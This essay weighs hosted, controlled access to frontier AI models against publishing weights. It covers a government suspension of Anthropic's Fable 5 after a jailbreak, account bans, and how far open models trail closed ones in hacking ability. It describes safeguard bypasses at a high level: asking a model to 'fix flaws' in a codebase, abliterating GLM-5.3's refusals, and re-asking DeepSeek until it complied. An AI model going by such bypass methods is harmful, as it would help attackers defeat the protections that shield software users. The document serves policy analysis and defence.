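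After this order, a provider might need to know its users' nationalities, even though they don't help with its usual task of identifying which account is misusing its model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

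**Why the government acted.** According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor, simple and already known, and the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its post of 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

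Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, attackers gained nothing from Fable that they couldn't get elsewhere, at least for the software in Amazon's report.

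A weak model and a strong one may both solve an easy problem, so the comparison does not show what the technique would have produced on harder software, where Fable's greater ability might have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, but the published comparison alone does not establish this. The government gave Anthropic no specific reasons in its letter, and nearly all the public detail about the technique comes from Anthropic, which lost its product because of it.

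**What users lost.** Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could go back to Opus 4.8. Few businesses had probably come to depend on a model that was three days old, and withdrawing it after a year would have been far more disruptive. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they used to find flaws in their own systems. Their case is odd because a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards has little bearing on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other US partners and its international partners when the controls ended on 30 June.

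Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, about 18 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for those platforms to restore access. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed the decision on X. The Miami Herald quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

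Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, probably because the technique resembled ordinary debugging.

Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The endorsement is awkward for the government because it covers the safeguards in place when the controls began. CAISI may, however, have judged them strong overall but weak against this one technique. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

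At the same time, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to its most advanced models, tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also started a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Anthropic did not describe any of this as a condition for lifting the controls, and some of it continued earlier work.

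None of the announced changes gave Anthropic a way to check nationality. If the government reissued the order, Anthropic would presumably have to switch the model off for everyone again.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, because companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones were serious. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic later published a fuller version and asked for criticism.

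By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the third, since asking a model to fix the flaws in some code takes little skill. With the scale, both sides would at least have had to say which criteria they disagreed about. But Anthropic wrote the scale after losing a model for 18 days, and had an interest in making that case look minor. Independent experts would have to decide how to weight each criterion.

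Anthropic could in principle have responded more narrowly by widening its filter at once and refining it later, as it had done with biology when it launched Fable. The wider filter would have had to catch requests to read and repair code, which many of Fable's users presumably wanted the model for, but it would have left the model available for contracts, essays and everything else. A change to the filter finally resolved the dispute.

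### The same order applied to published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the government could have ordered it on 12 June to take them down, and could have pressed American websites and cloud companies to remove their copies. But people around the world would already have had three days to download the model, and neither an order to Anthropic nor the new classifier would have affected the copies on their computers.

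The dispute would have been different if Fable's weights had been published. The government worried that a foreign user might get around the model's safeguards, but anyone with the weights could have removed them. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, publishing one would have come close to publishing both.

So the government could not have taken the same step. It could have made continued use illegal, and law-abiding companies would probably have complied, but the government was worried about other users.

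Published weights protect users from a mistaken withdrawal. A hospital that had downloaded a model to search its own software for flaws could keep using it even if a letter on a Friday evening ordered the developer to withdraw it. If the Fable order was a mistake, this counts in favour of publishing. But that mistake, which left users without Fable for 18 days, would have been much smaller than publishing a model in error, which can't be undone.

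### Cutting off countries and their companies

Anthropic has long refused to serve certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 it extended this rule to companies elsewhere whose owners are in those countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the regional restrictions to legal, regulatory and security risks.

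The extended rule excludes any company in which owners from unsupported regions hold more than 50%, directly or through other companies. It therefore excludes a software firm in Singapore that belongs to a company in Shanghai, even if all the firm's staff and customers are in Singapore. According to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, Anthropic argues that such subsidiaries could use Claude to develop applications that eventually serve hostile military and intelligence services.

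This rule revokes access without evidence of misuse, using ownership as a sign of what a company might do or be forced to do. Anthropic doesn't have to detect misuse before acting, but most of the excluded companies may never have planned any harm. A clear threshold is also easy to plan around. A parent company that reduces its share from 51% to 50% satisfies the rule, though its influence has hardly changed.

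Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that no major US AI company had imposed a formal public ban of this kind before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, since many Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. An Anthropic executive put the company's lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

The rule did not keep determined companies out. All of the distillation campaigns against Claude that Anthropic described in 2026 involved Chinese companies. The rule probably worked best against companies that obey contracts, but it also gave Anthropic a simple reason to close an account once it knew the owner. OpenAI's rule for resellers later did the same for OpenAI.

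Individuals can also lose access in large numbers. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, in the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports mass blocking of Russian accounts in October 2026, after Anthropic strengthened its checks in August and September. A student in Kazan who used Claude through a VPN to practise English was breaking the rules and may have lost access too. Anthropic said it was concerned about military and intelligence services, which are the users most able to find another way in.

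### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

OpenAI reportedly suspended a security researcher who had been using its tools to work on a television, citing "Cyber Abuse", and restored access 11 days later. The company says it allows reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). If the report is accurate, OpenAI's systems, or the people applying its rules, failed to recognise a kind of work the company permits.

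The mistake is understandable, because someone studying the software in their own television may ask the same questions as a burglar of smart homes, such as how it checks passwords and whether a stranger could get past them. But 11 days is a long time for a person whose income depends on the account. If the contract firm were suspended by mistake for that long, every lawyer who used its product would have no summaries, and some would have found another supplier before the appeal was over.

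Even a low error rate can produce many wrongful suspensions. If OpenAI suspended 10,000 accounts a week, which is within the range it reports for action against distillation, and was wrong about 1% of them, it would wrongly suspend about 100 people or companies a week, or more than 5,000 a year.

Users reported mass suspensions on 8 November 2026, and no official explanation has appeared. The reports fit a faulty classifier and a justified action against a large network equally well, because people who deserved a ban also complain, often saying they did nothing wrong. A short public statement of the number of accounts affected and the rule involved would have let outsiders begin to tell which explanation was right.

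An appeal normally asks the provider to review the case again. To be more than a repeat of the first decision, the review has to involve someone other than the original classifier examining the evidence, and the user has to know roughly what they are accused of. OpenAI's identity checks don't meet this standard because nobody can manually override their results. Its private monitoring system comes closer because a customer who appeals can choose to send the relevant text.

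Stored requests are useful to users accused of misuse as well as to the provider. The television researcher could point to 11-day-old conversations and explain them. If a customer has zero data retention and kept no copies, there are no conversations to explain, and the provider can't check whether it made a mistake.

Providers could estimate how often they suspend users wrongly by reviewing a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody appealed. This would be a better check than publishing how many suspensions they reverse on appeal, because some wrongly suspended users open a new account instead of appealing, and some users who broke the rules win their appeals with a convincing but false explanation.

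Many mistakes would also do less harm if providers began by revoking only part of a user's access. OpenAI could have withdrawn the researcher's access to cybersecurity help while it investigated the television case, and left the rest of the account working. This is unsuitable for an account that is carrying out an attack, when even a few hours' delay matters, but it would suit many doubtful cases.

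Providers can make the same complaint when they are the ones suspended. On 12 June, Anthropic objected that it had lost two models without receiving specific reasons, and said the government should block unsafe models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Users who receive a form email about "Cyber Abuse" could ask the company that sent it for the same kind of process.

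### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

A provider earns money from an abusive customer until it cuts the customer off. Anthropic estimated that customers whose use violated its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic gave the estimate as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed for that purpose, dated 26 October, warns that its contents are not complete and may change.

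Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives total revenue for those nine months as $33 billion, so the share is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so the estimate covers what these customers used before the company limited or ended their access.

The figure is good evidence that enforcement was slow compared with how fast these customers could spend. If Anthropic had stopped every violator at the first request, it would have earned almost nothing from them. The company told investors that finding and responding to violations takes time, that some users return with replacement accounts, and that the gap in enforcement is common across the industry. The figure is more believable than most in this field because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this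 number.

A total of $10 million does not show how long detection took. One large reseller spending $1 million a day would reach that total if Anthropic caught it after ten days, which would be expensive but fairly quick detection. A thousand small customers each spending $1,000 a month would reach it after ten months unnoticed, which would mean that monitoring had hardly worked.

The estimate is even less informative about dangerous use, and it doesn't mean that 5% to 7% of Claude's use was harmful. It measures revenue from customers flagged for breaching either the usage policies or the commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Sostav lists unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries among the violations. A reseller whose customers all write advertising copy could therefore contribute millions, far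 more than the few cents that might come from somebody who asked three questions about a pathogen.

Mint thinks the group probably includes other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers, though these companies may not make up most of it. If the 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba case had brought in an average of one dollar each, which is a guess, the total would have been $151 million, less than a tenth of even the lower estimate.

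The estimate also leaves out violators whom Anthropic hasn't found, and the company says the estimate may change as monitoring improves. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. A smaller share next year could result from faster bans or from violators learning to hide. To show which, Anthropic would have to publish the typical time between an account's first violation and its loss of access.

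Anthropic's financial incentive to ban a user depends on who bears the harm. A distiller pays Anthropic but may become a cheaper competitor, and a reseller may undercut its prices, so Anthropic has business reasons to stop both. A fraudster who pays his bills and cheats strangers costs the company little until the case becomes public. Anthropic's September report still describes many fraudsters that it banned, but outside pressure matters most in such cases because the provider gains least from acting. In the filing, Anthropic at least warns investors that stricter enforcement may slow growth, which should make it harder for them to object if growth does slow.

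### Commercial and political reasons for cutting off access

Providers can revoke access for reasons unrelated to misuse. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. SpaceX runs the competing Grok models, so a competitor now owned one of OpenAI's customers.

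Cursor's users faced losing OpenAI's models because the company that made their tool had a new owner, not because of how they had used the models. OpenAI proposed about 11 weeks' notice, which gives a business time to adapt. In a safety case, there may be no time for notice, and a provider that believes an account is attacking a hospital has to cut off the account immediately.

In practice, the two kinds of reason overlap. In Anthropic's view, its ownership rule protects national security, but the rule also excludes companies that might copy Claude. When OpenAI began to require approval for model routers in November, it gained better control over anonymous traffic and a say in which intermediaries could do business. Outsiders can ask whether the provider would treat another customer the same way for the same conduct, and whether the excluded customer could regain access by changing its conduct.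 Cursor could apparently regain access only by changing owners again.

Governments can use the same controls. Because a single company runs each closed model, one government letter to that company can affect every user in the world. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) during the Fable suspension that investors should have expected government intervention in technology powerful enough to frighten people. He thought the two sides would settle within 48 hours, which proved too optimistic, and that the same thing would happen again six weeks later. He also warned of a "chilling effect" on research and suggested that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, although he saw no real European alternative.

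If customers do move for that reason, revocation becomes less useful for safety. When a company in Jakarta switches to a downloaded model after losing Fable for 18 days, no provider monitors its use of that model, or the use of anyone who steals its credentials.

According to the prospectus, the president ordered federal agencies in February, before the June order, to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The government was giving up its own access, so other customers could keep using Claude, though Anthropic warned that the government's attitude could affect its relationships with them. It also told investors that the government could again impose restrictions like those on Fable.

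## What controlled access achieves before weights are published

A provider's controls prevent harm only if the people it refuses or bans have no equally good substitute. Losing Claude means little to a fraudster who can download a model that does the same job. The safety argument for keeping weights private therefore has four premises:

1. People will put a capable model to some harmful uses that its developer can't foresee.
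2. A provider that handles every request can notice these uses and respond.
3. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards.
4. No equally capable model is free to download.

If all four are true, keeping the weights private reduces harm. But other developers publish weights too, so the argument holds only until one of them publishes an equally capable model.

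### Harmful uses that nobody foresaw

OpenAI's first two years with GPT-3 support the premise that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse a model. The company prepared for disinformation and then found people using the model to write spam for dubious medical products. Prediction is less of a problem for the worst dangers, because researchers worried about AI help with hacking and biological weapons long before any model could give much. A developer can therefore test for both and use the results to decide whether to publish the weights. Keeping the model on its own servers still helps when the tests miss something, as when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards after its release.

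OpenAI said in its March 2024 comment to the US government that it can't predict all the beneficial ways people will use its models. Some of those uses need the weights, so a developer that withholds the weights for fear of unknown harms also prevents good uses it can't foresee.

### OpenAI's claim to the NTIA

In its comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was gathering views on published weights, OpenAI argued that disrupting the state-linked hackers "would not have been possible" if the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had been widely available.

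OpenAI is clearly right that it can't watch people who run a copy of a model on their own computers. But the hackers might not have bothered with a copy, because running a model as large as GPT-4 takes many expensive chips and people to look after them, while an account costs a few dollars. In the years since, criminals and spies have continued to use Claude and ChatGPT, although they could download good models for free. Some of the groups OpenAI banned might therefore have kept using its service and been caught anyway. OpenAI would have been justified in saying that it could no longer count on catching them.

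It's also doubtful that the ban hindered them much, since they had used the models mostly for translation, finding public information and writing simple code. By February 2024 they could download Meta's Llama 2 or Mistral's Mixtral. Both were weaker than GPT-4, but Mistral claimed that Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks, and it could translate a document or correct a short script. They could do much of the rest with search engines and translation software. For these tasks the fourth premise was already close to false, so the case is better evidence that hosting lets a provider observe misuse than that it prevents much of it.

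The argument is stronger for GTG-1002, the group that had Claude carry out most of its attacks in September 2025. A group that lost access to Claude could have tried another company's closed model, but open models (those whose weights anyone can download) were then well behind on this kind of work.

### What happens to safeguards after publication

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* confirmed that a developer permanently loses its controls over a model when it publishes the weights, and that people with the weights can often easily undo the model's trained refusals.

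The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers made an "abliterated" version by altering the weights to weaken the model's tendency to refuse (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

Attackers may be able to get past a model's safeguards without altering its weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

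Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with two earlier Chinese models, whose safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking a few more times.

A high refusal score can be misleading. The French company Mistral measured how often open models refused harmful cyber requests from three public test sets. Its own Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6%, and GLM-5.3 refused 87%, according to Mistral's chart. Because such a test uses a fixed list of prompts, it provides little evidence of how a model would respond to a person who keeps trying, and none of how it would respond after someone retrained it.

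The publisher keeps some influence over companies. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, the GLM-5.3 licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model and have revenue above a threshold to pass a security review by Z.ai. Their customers may then face filters much like those on a closed model. But those filters don't apply to a criminal who runs his own copy on a rented server, and he is unlikely to comply with the licence.

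### How far behind open models are

The fourth premise is the one that changes from month to month. Researchers test it by choosing a level of ability and comparing two dates:

lag = date an open model reaches the level − date a closed model first reached it

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in points was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

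AISI measured hacking ability separately by giving each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks in which it had to carry out a whole attack. One network had about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On that network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

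AISI summarises its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as a lag of four to seven months. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the leading closed models for hacking even then. The networks also had no defenders, so a model's progress through them doesn't predict whether it would succeed against a well-guarded company.

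CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

More recently, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index to calculate the lag for individual models on the day their weights were released. The first row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's publications.

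| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, on models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days |
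| Raschka, for Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days |

These figures don't show a steady trend, and the methods behind them differ. AISI found a smaller gap than in 2025, but Epoch's later estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's range, and Epoch's two general estimates differ by only a month.

Raschka's figures also show that a model's measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. The 64-day figure is the relevant one here because it measures how long that level of ability was available only in closed models. It understates the head start of the closed models' developers, who may use a model privately for months before releasing it.

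A single test can produce a very different result from an index. On ExploitBench, which asks models to attack a part of the Chrome browser, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. With so few successes, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, less than five months before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights.

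In November, the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, says a restricted version of GPT-6 Sol completed 81% of objectives and an open DeepSeek model completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company and use it to reach another. There, GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. So the fourth premise can be nearly false for one kind of attack and still true for a more complicated one, and it has been false for years for writing phishing emails.

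Cost does little to stop attackers. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights and needs powerful hardware, but an attacker can rent it. Vals paid $2 to $3 per attempt with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January and open-weight models match it five months later. In June, people whom no provider can ban will be able to use that skill. Controlled access will have only delayed the danger, although by then a newer closed model may have another dangerous skill that is still under control. The delay also depends on every leading developer keeping its best models closed. If one of five companies publishes a model as good as the others', the other four companies' controls stop very little.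 Distillation can shorten the delay further.

### What defenders can do in that time

For a few months, the provider can choose who first gets access to a model's new hacking capabilities. To benefit, a defender has to run the model on important software, confirm the flaws it finds and report them to whoever maintains the code. Someone then has to write and test a fix and get it onto users' machines.

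Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. The benefit depends on how many of these vulnerabilities users had a fix for before GLM-5.3 arrived.

Mediafax also carries a summary of a study of 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The second comparison seems fairer because the firms are more alike, but Anthropic chose the 13 and may have picked firms that were already about to look harder for flaws.

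Finding flaws can help attackers if the fixes reach users slowly. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update arrives on people's computers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to write thousands of fixes therefore also have to deliver them quickly.

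A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need months to replace the software in a scanner. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Defences against biological threats take even longer to prepare. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested better screening of synthetic DNA orders and public health systems that spot new outbreaks sooner. Governments and laboratories would need years for either, so a lead of four to seven months would help only if the work had started long before. OpenAI compared the developer's role to that of a security researcher who keeps a flaw secret while the software's maker repairs it. The comparison works badly for a weakness in the human immune system, which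 is harder to repair than most software flaws.

### Hosting first and publishing later

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model first, as Mistral did in October 2026. On 6 October, Stanciuc reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026) that Mistral Large 4 was available as a preview through an API and that the weights would follow on 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

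During those 23 days, Mistral could learn how people tried to use the model, including in ways no tester had thought of. It could see which harmful requests the model answered and train the model to refuse them. If Mistral had discovered a serious danger, it could have warned the people at risk or decided not to publish the weights.

A short preview is a weak test of what will happen after the weights are published. Misuse by one user in a million may not appear in a three-week preview. A careful criminal who knows the publication date has good reason to wait for a copy that sends no records to the developer. Prompting the model also doesn't show what it could do after someone retrains it on stolen passwords or virus research.

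Mistral also published a different model from the one it had previewed. It trained the model further during the three weeks, and the model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. Any misuse in the preview involved the weaker version. If a developer wants a preview to count as a safety test, it should publish the version it tested or repeat the test on the new one.

Z.ai took a similar route with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August. It said it spent about two weeks on safety evaluation and hardening before releasing the weights. Anthropic's results a month later suggest that the hardening did little to stop anyone determined to get around it. Neither of the companies releasing weights appears to have said beforehand what finding would have made it cancel publication, and announcing a date in advance makes cancelling more embarrassing.

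### gpt-oss and harmful fine-tuning

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI argued that developers should test an open model in the forms that malicious users could give it, including fine-tuned ones. It tested gpt-oss this way before releasing the two open models in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges that required breaking into a system. They then compared the trained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other open models.

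Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what other open models could already do, and OpenAI published its weights.

This test addresses the problem in the third premise. A preview shows what users do with the safeguards in place, while harmful fine-tuning tests the model as if someone had removed them. But "worst case" here means the worst that one team could manage in 2025. Nobody can recall gpt-oss if someone finds a better way to train it in 2027, or connects it to tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran the test. The test also covered only the dangers that OpenAI chose to train for, so it can't replace a preview for discovering unexpected misuse.

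Epoch's data supports the view that gpt-oss changed little. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141 for general ability. One of Alibaba's open Qwen models, released eleven days earlier, scores 146, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, scores 150. The margins of error for the two open models overlap, but the data shows no sign that gpt-oss was well ahead of what people could already download.

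A developer could combine the approaches by hosting the final version for a few months, watching how people misuse it, and training copies to do those same things better. The developer would then have some idea of what misuse people attempt and how well the model could do it after further training. This would take longer than Mistral's 23 days, and a rival might publish weights first.

### Whether open models add to the risk

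Critics of restricted release argue that its supporters blame open models for dangers that already exist. A person can use a search engine to find instructions for a phishing campaign. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of existing technology.

The framework for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds, has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, establishes how large the risk already is, assesses how well existing defences work, looks for evidence of marginal risk, estimates how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. The researchers who developed the framework applied it to earlier studies and found too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks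 and bioweapons.

This is a good objection to OpenAI's NTIA claim. OpenAI described what the hackers could have done with the weights but did not compare it with what they could already do. The objection also explains why publishing gpt-oss was easier to defend than publishing GPT-5 would have been.

But thin evidence of added risk in early 2024 did not show that the added risk was small, and developers have to make release decisions before the evidence exists. Each time someone publishes a stronger model, it also becomes easier for the next one to show little added risk over existing tools. If every open model is only slightly better than the last, each adds little risk by itself, but the total may be large after two years. The most important release is the first to give everyone a dangerous new skill, and by Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 came close to being that release for building cyberattacks.

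Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, treated GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings. A few weeks after its release, he saw little public evidence that it had changed much. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble.

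A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he's nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He also points out that an attack takes more than a flaw. Someone using the Firefox method, for example, still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

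The wave in October doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 helped attackers. Defenders who find and disclose flaws faster would produce a similar wave, and some of them were using closed models. To measure what GLM-5.3 added, investigators would have to know which model the attackers used, but the developer of an open model has no log of its use by others. Because open models are hard to monitor, it is also hard to show whether they cause harm.

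### Outside research

Hosting makes some research harder. The provider hides the model's inner workings and can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. AISI says that some of its safety work requires access to the weights. Anthropic ran tests on altered GLM-5.3 that an outsider could not have run on Claude.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examine what kinds of access researchers need and propose that developers offer a research API. The API could let approved researchers see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, inspect its internal workings or fine-tune it, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

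A research API would address much of the technical complaint, but the developer would still decide who gets approval, and it has an interest in avoiding embarrassing results. A government institute or a group of universities could make those decisions instead. Detailed outputs also create a security risk, because they are useful to anyone who wants to copy the model.

Controlled access also does less damage to research because open models soon catch up with closed ones. A scientist studying how language models lie in general can use an open model about as good as the closed ones of a few months earlier. But that doesn't help someone who suspects a fault in a particular closed model that millions of people use.

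### Concentration of power

Under controlled access, a few companies decide who may use the most capable systems. Shevlane replies that public bodies could set the rules, but this does not address customers' dependence on the provider. According to AISI, the benefits of open models include being able to run them privately and knowing that no provider can change or discontinue them. The foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June did not have that protection.

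Giving defenders early access also concentrates power. The 13 firms in the Mythos study included Apple, Microsoft and only one bank, JPMorganChase, so a small bank competing with JPMorganChase had to wait. One finding suggests that outsiders may have gained indirectly, because independent researchers who are paid for each flaw they report moved from the 13 firms' software to other companies' software.

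Hugging Face's experience in July is a stronger argument for open models. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for its defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Both could be right, because Hugging Face, as an AI company, has the staff to deploy a downloaded model in an emergency, but most victims of attacks do not.

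The case shows that providers need a way to approve a defender within hours. Defenders may not need the newest weights, since GLM-5.2 was useful despite being months behind the best closed models. If defenders can do well with older models, they lose less when providers keep the newest weights private for a while.

### Safety as a cover for commerce

Companies also make money by keeping their weights private. OpenAI listed revenue first when it explained why it offered GPT-3 through an API. Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3, a cheaper rival, less than a month before filing its share prospectus.

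Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and attracting outside developers among them. Mistral advertises Large 4 to organisations that want control over their own AI. Commercial motives on either side are a reason to look for independent evidence. Some exists for GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most cyber-capable open model twelve days before Anthropic's report.

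Outsiders can use the fourth premise to test whether a developer is sincere about safety. Once people can download a model that is better at everything dangerous, the developer has little safety reason to withhold an old one. It may still want to protect its trade secrets or its sales, and it is entitled to say so. If it wants people to believe that safety is the main reason, it could announce in advance which results, or which rival's release, would lead it to publish the weights of a retired model.
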